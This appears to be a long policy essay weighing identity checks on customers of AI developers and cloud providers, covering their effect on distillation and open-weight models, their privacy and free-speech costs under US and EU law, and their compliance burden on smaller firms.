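Even the highest price might not deter a hacker who needs only one account and expects to steal valuable data. The number of accounts in the last column is close to the number Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign. At $50 per identity, buying that many would add about 4 cents to each of the campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, and at $500 it would add about 43 cents. A large company might pay either price, but a small laboratory could find the higher one unaffordable.

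Banning accounts quickly raises a distiller's costs, as a higher price per identity would. A distiller who wants to keep 1,000 accounts running for 45 days needs 1,000 identities if the developer never notices. If the developer bans each account after five days, the distiller needs 9,000, and at $50 each the cost rises from $50,000 to $450,000. A limit of one account per person, like OpenAI's, prevents the distiller from reusing an identity. Identity checks and monitoring therefore multiply each other's effect against anyone who needs many accounts.

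The figures in the table also depend on the price per identity staying the same however many someone buys. Sellers might discount large orders, or charge more if they run out of willing people. Predicting the effect of a check well requires knowing which of these happens.

### Borrowed names, forged papers, resellers and governments

A borrowed identity belongs to a real person who lends or sells it, so every document is genuine. Comparing a selfie with a passport shows that the owner was present at sign-up, but not who uses the account afterwards. Continued monitoring is more useful. A developer might ask for a new check when an account's activity changes completely, although this can also happen because the owner changes jobs or shares a computer.

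Companies can make forgery harder by requiring a physical document, comparing its details with official records where the law allows, or confirming a professional certificate with its issuer. These checks work only if someone reviews the results. Brookings reports that when Luxembourg opened its register of company owners in 2019, one entry listed a one-year-old as the owner of a major coal company.

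A developer can require its resellers to check their customers, but it then depends on businesses that profit from signing people up. BYU News' *No ID needed* describes an experiment in which researchers used 21 email aliases to ask firms around the world to set up shell companies. Nearly half of the firms did not ask for the identification the law required. A developer would have to test its resellers in a similar way or verify the final customer itself, as Anthropic does in its cyber programme.

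An identity check can do little more than delay a government, which can issue real passports to its agents and give a front company staff, offices and genuine contracts. A limit on the number of users would reduce what the government got from each front company. To keep out a hostile intelligence service, a developer has to rely mainly on monitoring how accounts are used, on warnings from its own government, and on limiting some abilities to a few well-known organisations.

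In all four cases, the checks are hardest on people who need many accounts or have few resources. Some attackers are also careless. As Avis (2026) notes in *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter sceptical of identity checks, investigators in the South Korean case got their first clues from files the attacker mistakenly left online, not from a customer record. But those files did not establish who the attacker was, so Avis goes too far in arguing that an identity register would have done no better.

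### How long do checks last against open-weight models?

Once someone releases an open-weight model that matches a closed model's dangerous ability, checks on the closed model's customers no longer keep that ability from anyone who can run the open one. The checks can therefore help only while open-weight models lag behind, which is usually a matter of months. The lag varies by ability. An open-weight model that is nearly as good as the leading closed models at answering questions may be much worse at carrying out a long cyberattack.

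A critic can reasonably ask whether a few months justify collecting identity documents from large numbers of people. Companies will still have the documents long after the dangerous capabilities the checks were meant to restrict are available to everyone. American rules would also not apply to developers in other countries. Avis reports that the German company Aleph Alpha released an open-weight model called Kolibri on 3 October, under a licence that allows almost any use, and Chinese companies release many such models. Strict checks might encourage people to switch to open-weight models, where no developer could see what they were doing.

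Supporters reply that defenders can use those months. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a hospital's software and a vetted security firm reports it. The supplier takes one month to write a patch, and the hospital takes two more to install it. If open-weight models lag by three months, the hospital finishes just as attackers get a tool that can find the flaw. If they lag by eight months, the hospital finishes five months earlier than that. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old scanner is exposed in both cases.

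The advantage can also last longer than the lag, because developers keep releasing better models. If each one reaches vetted defenders first, defenders stay several months ahead for as long as the lag continues. But they have to use that time to repair flaws. A vetted group that includes large software companies but not the people who maintain hospital networks will find many flaws that nobody repairs.

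A delay is less useful in biology than in software security. Software makers can distribute a repair within days, but new vaccines, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment can take years. The knowledge needed to make a particular pathogen also does not change much, so an open-weight model that can teach it is dangerous however far ahead the closed models are. Checks by closed developers can delay an attacker's access to that knowledge but cannot prevent it. They are still useful if governments act during the delay, for instance by requiring DNA sellers to screen their orders, because an attacker needs materials as well as instructions.

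Identity checks may themselves lengthen the lag. If open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, checks that slowed distillation would keep every other check useful for longer. Anthropic has not measured how much the copying helped its rivals, so the extra time could be days or months.

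## What do identity checks cost in privacy and free speech?

Identity checks can harm honest users in three ways. Their documents can leak. A record linking their name to their questions can also leak, or the police or a court can demand it. And people may stop asking about sensitive subjects because they know someone could find out.

Suppose the Canadian founder of the hospital-security firm uses one verified AI account for everything. A thief who stole the image of her driver's licence could try to open a bank account in her name. Her work requests would show an attacker which hospitals have unrepaired flaws, and her questions about her work visa might interest immigration officials. To be safe, she might stop asking about the visa. If the company deleted the licence image after checking it, no one could steal it from the company later, but the company would still know who had asked the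 questions.

### Stolen identity documents

The clearest case of such a theft happened at Discord, a chat service. According to its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder got into its customer support records and may have obtained photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. The records also contained names, email addresses, internet addresses and messages to support staff.

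Discord said a data breach exposed the IDs of 70,000 users, while the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers wanted a ransom, so they had reason to exaggerate, and Discord had reason to prefer a low estimate. Both figures could be right only if the hackers had almost 30 photos per user on average. Discord blamed a breach at a contractor, 5CA, but BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) reports that 5CA denied any compromise of its own systems.

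The contractor had the photos because it reviewed users' appeals of decisions about their age. If software does the checking, a company can delete most documents within minutes, but an appeal usually requires a person to look at the document, so someone has to keep it until then. AI companies have the same problem. Anthropic's staff can view a stored ID when a user appeals, which is fairer to people the software wrongly rejects but gives a thief more to steal.

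### What researchers found at Persona

In February 2026, three security researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a publicly accessible test site. Persona checks identities for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing a selfie with pictures of politicians, and contained a feature for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. The site's address suggested government use, and its codename, "onyx", matched the name of a surveillance product used by US immigration enforcement.

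The researchers did not find anyone's documents. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's account of the incident, Harris (2026) explains that the files were a readable version of code that every visitor's browser already downloads. The site had never held customer data, and Persona shut it down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the findings. Harris admits that the company had no clear policy on publishing such files. Persona told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks and that the company does not work with any federal agency.

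The incident therefore showed what Persona's software can do, which is much less serious than losing 70,000 ID photos. But it led to some of the most detailed public information about how OpenAI screens its users. One of the researchers published an email exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song (Celeste, 2026, *the watchers, pt. 2*). Public security certificates showed that a Persona service called "openai-watchlistdb" had been running since November 2023, about 17 months before OpenAI introduced Verified Organization.

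Song replied that the service compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and did not examine faces. He said that Persona sends no OpenAI data to FinCEN. He also said that Persona allows its customers to keep data for up to three years, that OpenAI has chosen one year, and that Persona immediately schedules documents from age checks for deletion. Celeste could confirm the dates of the certificates but none of these statements. Song did not say whether the police can obtain data about people who fail the screening.

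Song also wrote that more than 99 percent of matches against lists of sanctioned people and politicians are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40 percent of the false matches. Someone with a common name may therefore have trouble with every company that uses such a list. Persona offers its other customers face comparison to clear people who are wrongly matched, if those people consent. Collecting only a few details does less to protect the privacy of people who are wrongly matched, because they then have to provide much more.

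### Who can read the conversations?

Identity checks would make stolen chats more harmful. Some chats already identify their authors, because people paste in letters and CVs, and a thief who also obtained the account records could match the rest to verified names. A stolen passport image can help a thief commit fraud, but a stolen chat can reveal an illness, an affair or an unreported crime. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

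Courts can also prevent a company from deleting conversations. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, in a copyright case that the *New York Times* and others had brought against the company. The order covered new conversations until that September. Users who had deleted their chats had no part in the lawsuit.

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, US prosecutors can get the name, address and payment details of a customer of an email or similar service with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, but they normally need a warrant to get the contents of the account. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it with email and data storage in mind. If it does, identity checks would make a subpoena more useful, because the name on the account would be real.

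The Cato Institute expects that regulators who found AI logs useful would press companies to keep them for five years, as banks keep their records. OpenAI normally keeps API requests for 30 days, so under a five-year rule it would hold about 60 times as much data at any moment if use stayed constant.

A company may also send a conversation to the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the referral policies of major US AI companies using "contextual integrity", the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to share a symptom with a specialist but not with an employer. People have had little time to form similar expectations about chatbots, so a company that reports users should tell them in advance what it will report.

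### Do people ask less when they think someone is watching?

Cato predicts that security researchers, academics and journalists will stop asking how attacks work, or will move to foreign and open-weight models, if they know the government might review their questions. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for identity checks on AI users. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a large scale, including through a programme called PRISM.

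Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "nuclear enrichment", from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles from keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before June 2013 to 2,249,095 afterwards, a drop of 19 percent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a drop of nearly 30 percent.

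A comparison of averages cannot show that the leaks caused the drop, so Penney also fitted a statistical model that allowed for the existing trend and for total traffic to English Wikipedia. He found an immediate fall after June 2013 and a lasting change in the trend. But he had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone. Other events also affect interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised the average before the leaks.

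Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is below the middle of the scale, though Penney treats it as evidence of avoidance. It fits better with a minority of people avoiding the topics while most do not.

An earlier study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes 2014), Tucker explains that they followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Independent raters had judged whether each term could get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about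 5 percent. Vice reports a drop of about 2.2 percentage points from the study, which may describe the same fall on Google's index. In the other countries, people also searched less for personal subjects such as "eating disorder".

Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had expected an effect and Tucker had not, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the result. But Google's index measures relative interest in a term, so it cannot show how many people stopped searching or whether they used another search engine.

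These studies suggest a modest effect, concentrated on subjects that people think could get them into trouble. Identity checks on AI users might have a larger effect because users must hand over a document, or a smaller one because an AI company is not a spy agency. The people who stay away will include some of those the checks are meant to deter. But if 200,000 people were asking a chatbot about dangerous pathogens and 5 percent of them stopped, nearly all of those 10,000 would be students, patients, writers and curious people.

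Some users already worry about the government seeing what they tell chatbots. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine of 18 women who had used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health were concerned about government access to such conversations, including ones about abortion. The sample is tiny and would not have included women who were too worried to ask a chatbot.

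### Can the US government require companies to keep these records?

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks keep records about their customers. The majority reasoned that a bank does not search anyone merely by keeping a record, and that the government would still need legal process to see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had joined the challenge, argued that the records would expose its members and donors. The Court called this claim premature because the government had not asked for the records. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting duties would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

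Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court decided that customers have no protected privacy interest in their bank records. Agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks, which did not tell him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective, but the Court held that he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. Congress responded in 1978 by giving bank customers a statutory right to notice of many government requests for their records, though not of suspicious activity reports.

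A law that made AI companies verify and record names would closely resemble the law the Court upheld in 1974. Conversations are harder to compare with bank records. The government could argue under *Miller* that users voluntarily share their questions with a company. Users could reply that the Court described Miller's cheques as commercial instruments, not confidential communications. They could also cite *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's mobile phone location records even though the phone company held them. Lawyers differ on how far *Carpenter* reaches, and the Court has not applied it to chatbots.

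A law requiring AI developers to monitor their customers might also make it harder to convict the people they catch. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, does not normally apply to a private company that examines its own customers' accounts, but it can apply if the company acts as an agent of the government. For this reason, the federal law on child sexual abuse images requires online companies to report what they find but does not require them to look for it. Cato notes that the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury designate an institution as an "agent of the United States Government", and worries that an AI law could quietly do the same. A criminal defendant could then argue that the developer had needed a warrant to read his chats.

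### Is there a right to ask questions anonymously?

The First Amendment protects some anonymous speech. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her and held that an author's decision to remain anonymous is part of the freedom of speech. A person who uses a chatbot to draft an anonymous leaflet has a similar interest in anonymity, although she could still publish it anonymously after showing the AI company her passport.

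Most chatbot users are looking for information, which makes them more like readers than authors. A better precedent for them may be *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office held foreign mail that it considered communist propaganda unless the recipient returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement because people would hesitate to ask for such mail in writing. An identity check could likewise deter people from asking a chatbot about controversial subjects. The analogy depends on the law treating a model's answers as speech that users have a right to receive. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide that question early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI.

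In 2021, the Court also struck down a California rule that made charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors (*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*). The state wanted the names on hand for fraud investigations, but it had rarely used them and had accidentally published some confidential filings. Opponents of AI identity checks could make the same argument against collecting millions of names to find a few criminals. Companies would help the government answer that argument by publishing evidence that their existing checks work.

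Supporters of compulsory checks can cite a newer decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The six justices in the majority applied an intermediate test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They reasoned that a state may keep this material from children and that proving one's age is an incidental burden on adults. The three dissenters wanted the stricter test that courts normally apply to laws that single out speech by its content.

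Lawyers disagree about how much further this reasoning goes. Some say courts now accept ID checks as an ordinary way to enforce an age limit, so a chatbot law could require them too. Others point out that the justices relied on children having no right to see the material at issue, whereas most chatbot answers are lawful for everyone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took a narrower view in August 2025. He agreed with the Court's order letting Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

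The Texas law also forbids whoever does the checking from keeping identifying information, while a bank must keep it for years. *Paxton* therefore gives more support to the GUARD Act, which concerns age and limits the data companies may collect, than to a law modelled on banking. Courts might judge a rule limited to hacking tools more leniently, reasoning that it regulates a dangerous service. But a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech, so this question is also open.

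Anyone challenging a new law would also have to show a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about the Army collecting information on civilians, the Supreme Court held that feeling deterred by surveillance is not enough. It dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds in 2013, according to Penney. Someone who lost an AI account for refusing to show ID would have a clearer injury than someone who only feared that an official might read her chats.

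These rights don't normally apply to checks that a company chooses to make for its own reasons, because the Constitution restrains governments. Anthropic and OpenAI can ask any American for a passport without raising a First Amendment question, but they must still follow privacy statutes such as the Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face.

### What would European law allow?

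The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as governments, including American companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company must have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Banks can rely on one of these, legal obligation, because EU anti-money-laundering rules require them to identify their customers. AI developers have no equivalent rule, and an American law would not give them this ground because the obligation must come from the EU or one of its member states.

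An American developer would therefore probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the rights of its users. It would have a good case for checking a customer who wanted help attacking networks, but a poor one for checking someone who wanted a recipe. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation also limits a company to the data necessary for its purpose. A company that needs to know only whether a user is an adult should not keep her passport number, and one that needs to recognise a banned customer should keep only the data required to do so.

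Face checks are subject to stricter rules. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and the most useful one for an AI company is the person's explicit consent. A photograph becomes biometric data only when software measures the face to confirm whose it is. Anthropic's "facial geometry template" appears to fit this description. Consent must also be freely given, which is doubtful if a user who refuses loses her account. A company could reduce the risk that consent is invalid by offering another method, such as showing the document to an employee on a video call.

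A new EU law could require developers to check users' identities, but it would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to require companies to keep all users' names to fight crime, but set much tighter limits on records of whom people contacted and where they were. If the court applied this approach to AI, it could uphold a duty to record names but would probably strike down a duty to store everyone's conversations.

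The same court ruled in 2022 against giving the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. EU countries therefore could not easily make such a register public, as Britain did with its property register. The British register seems to have deterred some buyers partly because anyone could read it.

Checks by compute providers raise fewer of these problems. Most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies, which the GDPR does not protect, and a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses without reading its data. But Egan and Heim's scheme would still collect the birth dates and home addresses of key staff and owners, which are personal data.

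### Civil liberties groups and their critics

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, opposes the GUARD Act and has called it a surveillance mandate disguised as child safety. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argues that stores of identity documents would become "honeypots" for hackers, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026). NetChoice's members would have to pay for the checks, so privacy is not its only motive, but the Discord theft supports its prediction. IBTimes UK also reports that the bill would make companies verify users again periodically. That could expose people's documents repeatedly even if each company deleted them promptly.

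Critics raised similar privacy concerns about the 2024 cloud proposal because providers would have had to question Americans too. An American who rented a server to publish anonymous criticism of his employer might have had to identify himself to the provider, which could then have been subpoenaed for his name.

Supporters reply that most customers already identify themselves when they pay. A subscriber who uses a credit card has given the company a name that her bank has checked. This suggests that a verified name would add little to what an investigator can already learn about many paying customers. The argument does not apply to people who use free chatbots. Card payments also do not require a face scan, and a thief cannot use a stolen card number to pass as its owner at a border.

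Supporters also argue that developers need only check users who want access to dangerous capabilities. BlueDot Impact's proposal works this way, and Cato accepts checks on early-access partners. A narrow rule would fit the law better, since *Bonta* and the GDPR both weigh against collecting unnecessary data. It would also leave most private conversations alone.

The remaining worry is that a narrow rule will expand. Banks began by identifying people who moved large amounts of cash, and the government now proposes to confirm that banks may ask about immigration status. A law could make expansion harder by listing the AI abilities it covers, requiring a new vote to add one, and forbidding officials to use the records for any other purpose. Companies could help by not linking a customer's verified account to her ordinary one. The founder could then use her verified account to test hospital networks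 and her ordinary one to ask about her visa.

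## What would the checks do to innovation and competition?

Much of the cost of checking customers is the same however many customers a company has. The company has to write the procedures, connect its sign-up page to an identity-checking service, train staff and keep the programme up to date. An established company can spread these costs over millions of accounts, but a new one cannot.

The most detailed public cost estimate comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024), for its unfinished rule on cloud companies' foreign customers. It assumed that a manager and a lawyer would spend a combined 12 hours reading the rule, costing $1,806, and that the manager would spend another 80 hours designing an identification programme, costing $9,440. Updating the programme would cost $4,872 to $39,624 a year, and certifying it $1,729 to $3,617. A provider with no foreign resellers would therefore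 spend $17,847 to $54,487 in its first year, excluding the cost of checking customers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized internet companies, cited a much higher figure from one of its members, who estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Existing sign-up systems collect what a company needs to send an invoice, so engineers would have to rebuild them to compare identity documents with live photographs.

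Suppose two AI developers face the same duty, and one has 1,000 customers while the other has a million.

| Estimate of the fixed cost | First-year total | Cost per customer with 1,000 customers | Cost per customer with 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, low | $17,847 | $17.85 | 2 cents |
| Commerce, high | $54,487 | $54.49 | 5 cents |
| Coalition member | $1 million | $1,000 | $1 |

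If each customer pays $20 a month, Commerce's high estimate would equal more than a fifth of the small developer's revenue for the year, and the coalition member's estimate would equal more than four years' revenue. Either cost would be very small relative to the large developer's revenue.

Each check also costs something. Commerce estimated that each new account would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. A developer with a million new customers would buy software to do most of the work instead of paying $39 million. A developer with a few hundred might find it cheaper to do the checks by hand, so a small company could also pay more per check than a large one.

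The coalition called the $39 figure far too low and cited a survey in which banks put the cost of one review at between $500 and $4,500. The survey was published by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Most of the banks completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had at least 500 people working on them, so each employee completed about eight a month at most. Reviews that slow must involve complicated corporate clients, so they say little about the cost of opening an ordinary cloud account. But 20 minutes is also too short to verify the owners of a foreign company with several layers of shareholders. The coalition has a stronger case on volume. Commerce assumed that each provider would open only 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year, and a web host with 100,000 would pay $3.9 million at Commerce's own rate.

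Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It counted 25 main providers, but the number of companies would be 1,837 if every US telecommunications reseller also sold cloud services. In the high estimate, about 58 percent of the cost did not depend on the number of accounts.

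### Refusing whole groups of customers

A company that finds some customers too expensive to assess can refuse them all. When banks close the accounts of a whole class of customers without judging each one, the practice is called de-risking. It makes commercial sense whenever:

profit from the customer < cost of the check + (chance of a violation × penalty)

Suppose an independent security researcher brings a developer $100 a year in profit, and a review costs $39. If one researcher in 10,000 is a criminal whom the review misses, and the developer is fined $5 million as a result, the expected penalty is $500 per researcher. The developer would lose an average of $439 on each one, so it would do better to turn them all away. A more careful review might catch the criminal, but if it cost $200, the developer would still lose money on every honest researcher.

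Banks have done this on a large scale. Correspondent banks hold accounts for foreign banks, which use them to send money abroad. According to the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of their payments grew. In February 2015, Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of companies that handled much of the money Somalis in the United States sent home.

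In 2018, the GAO estimated that 80 percent of banks near the US-Mexico border had recently closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The estimate counts any bank that closed even one account for this reason, so it does not measure how many customers were affected, and some of those customers may have been launderers. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Most of them complained about delays and extra questions, and only 6 percent had lost an account.

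The customers that banks drop are usually those that bring in little profit. In a 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury identified small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with few transactions as affected customers, and concluded that profitability was the main reason banks closed their accounts. Anti-money-laundering rules contribute by making each customer more expensive to serve, but banks would have dropped some of these customers anyway.

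AI developers could refuse several groups for similar reasons:

- **Independent security researchers.** A researcher who finds flaws in her spare time already cannot apply for Anthropic's or OpenAI's tools for authorised attacks, however good her record.
- **People without accepted documents.** The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them are also offline, so far fewer would lose access to an AI model. But OpenAI's refusal of scans and digital licences also affects people who have identification of another kind.
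- **People from countries a company does not serve.** Because OpenAI's check on organisations required an ID from a country its API supports, an Iranian engineer living legally in Toronto could have proved exactly who she was and still failed.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also worried about people under repressive governments who use private networks and foreign file storage to avoid surveillance. As foreigners, they would have had to identify themselves under the cloud proposal, and providers might have had to refuse those whose identities they could not verify.

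A refusal by an AI company usually does less harm than a refusal by a bank, because it is easier to live without a chatbot than without a bank account. A developer can also withhold one dangerous ability and keep the customer, but whether it does so depends on the penalties. If a law punished developers only for serving the wrong person, they would have little reason to look closely at an unusual but honest customer. A regulator could reduce this problem by protecting developers that followed reasonable procedures, or by requiring them to explain refusals and allow appeals.

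### Seeing foreign customers or driving them away

Supporters of checks on compute customers argue that the checks would help the United States protect its lead in AI and see who was training powerful models. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, identified three aims in this case as the comment period on the cloud proposal closed: to make American servers harder for foreign hackers to use, to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, and to learn about models that might be dangerous in other ways. The reports would have covered only the few foreign companies able to afford to train powerful models, and Commerce could have cut off a customer it considered a threat.

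The same power worried American allies. Allison and Triolo report that French AI experts told President Emmanuel Macron that the reporting scheme endangered trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Some governments in Europe and Asia already disliked depending on American cloud companies. Allison and Triolo expected the rule to help politicians who wanted to favour local providers, and thought privacy campaigners might use it to challenge transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States.

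The cloud industry made a similar argument to Commerce. In a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), 11 trade associations, including a Japanese electronics group and a German industry body, feared that foreign customers would think American companies were collecting their details for the police. They asked Commerce to limit the reports on AI training to customers from countries of concern. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Voci (2024) added that most foreign cloud companies do not verify identities, so customers who disliked the questions could switch to them. He also warned that Chinese cloud companies were selling below cost in emerging markets to win customers.

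These groups represent companies that would have paid for the checks, and none of them estimated how many customers would leave. But even a small loss of customers would cost more than compliance. Allison and Triolo put the market for renting cloud infrastructure at roughly $180 billion, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds. Losing 1 percent of their revenue from this market would cost the three companies about $1.2 billion a year, seven times Commerce's highest estimate of the compliance costs. Commerce did not include lost customers in that estimate, and it said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

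Allison and Triolo expected the rule to survive complaints from industry and allies, but it never took effect, so events since 2024 have not settled the argument. Still, three developments provide some evidence.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could still apply to Chinese companies that had turned to data centres in South-East Asia, because those data centres used American chips. For now, a foreign customer who leaves an American cloud company may still be subject to American rules. That would change if data centres could buy equally good chips from China.

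Second, customers of AI models can leave more completely. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies that Chinese firms own, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, quickly offered cheaper service and free use to Claude customers who switched. Neither Anthropic nor the US government can see what those customers do on a Chinese model. The episode shows that a competitor is ready to take customers who leave, but because this was a ban, it does not show how many would leave to avoid showing a passport.

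Third, the June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off customers in friendly countries from two models overnight, giving allies a concrete example of what they had feared in 2024. Nobody has published a count of how many customers then moved to another supplier.

The national-security case is therefore stronger for checking customers who rent thousands of advanced chips than for checking everyone who uses a model. Few customers rent that many chips, they have few alternatives, and it is useful to know what they are doing. Requiring every foreign chatbot customer to show a passport would drive away many people whose use has nothing to do with security.

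Allison and Triolo proposed a way to collect the information without American cloud companies losing customers. AI developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected details under agreed rules. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. This would answer much of the French objection, but it depends on governments trusting one another's checks. Allison and Triolo expected China, the country Washington most wants to know about, to be the hardest to include.

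### Do checks protect the largest companies?

The Cato Institute argues that compliance costs could give the leading AI companies a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out. It also expects some entrepreneurs to avoid cybersecurity products to escape the extra supervision, which would leave fewer people working on defence. NetChoice (2024) warned that the cloud proposal could increase the government's dependence on a single technology vendor. Commerce itself described the cloud market as already dominated by four large providers.

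Trade associations that represent the large cloud companies lobbied against the rule alongside those that represent small ones. This is some evidence against the claim that the rule would protect large companies from competition, though a company can oppose a rule because of its cost and still benefit if it hurts rivals more.

The harm to smaller rivals would depend on what they make. A $1 million identification programme would add 1 percent to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on training a model, and the price of chips and talent keeps out far more competitors than customer checks would. The burden would be much greater for a start-up that adapts an open-weight model to find software flaws, or a university laboratory that hosts a protein model, because checking users might cost them more than the model did.

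Checks could also make customers less willing to try a new company. Someone who has already sent Anthropic her passport and her firm's contracts may not want to send them to a developer she has barely heard of. If each company runs its own checks, the first one to verify a customer has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its model.

A small firm with good evidence can still gain from a trusted access programme. The hospital-security firm would get a more useful model than Anthropic offers the public, and would benefit if the access was worth more than the cost of applying.

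Supporters of compulsory checks reply that a law can protect small companies through thresholds, exemptions and shared services. The cloud proposal included exemptions and shared services but no threshold. Commerce considered excluding small companies but decided against it, because hackers could then rent servers from them to attack others. About 99 percent of the resellers it counted had 500 or fewer employees, so excluding small companies would have exempted nearly all of them. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this problem better than one based on company size, because small developers with dangerous models would still have to check their customers. Large developers would have no checks to run if their models had no dangerous abilities.

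The proposal's main exemption was for providers that ran an approved programme to detect abuse. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, such a provider would have watched for warning signs and verified only suspicious customers. Commerce would have looked favourably on members of an industry consortium that offered its tools to smaller providers. The exemption might suit companies that already monitor their accounts well, such as the big cloud companies. A small provider would have needed approval from its board and from Commerce, and Voci feared that it might also have to build an identification programme while it waited. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) supported the idea but asked for time to set a programme up, a list of minimum elements, and due process before Commerce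 revoked an exemption. Without these, the exemption would have been most useful to companies with large legal teams.

Sharing the work of identifying customers is more promising. The U.S. Department of Commerce would have let a reseller adopt the identification programme of the company whose services it sold instead of writing its own. Firms such as Persona already sell identity checks, which turns part of the fixed cost into a cost per customer. A small developer would still have to connect the service to its own systems, decide difficult cases and answer for mistakes.

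Banks have had most of these remedies for years, but small banks still pay proportionately more to comply. A bank can fit its identification programme to its size and risks, hire outside firms, and in some circumstances rely on another financial institution's checks. In 2020 the GAO reported that anti-money-laundering compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it examined, and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. A 2016 study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found a wider gap for banking regulation as a whole. Compliance averaged 8.7 percent of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at those with between $1 billion and $10 billion.

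Officials have also tended to underestimate these costs. When FinCEN and the US securities regulator proposed customer identification for investment advisers, the SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the federal government, objected that the agencies might have understated the effect on small firms. It had raised the same concern about a related FinCEN proposal, which used the wrong size standard to identify small firms.

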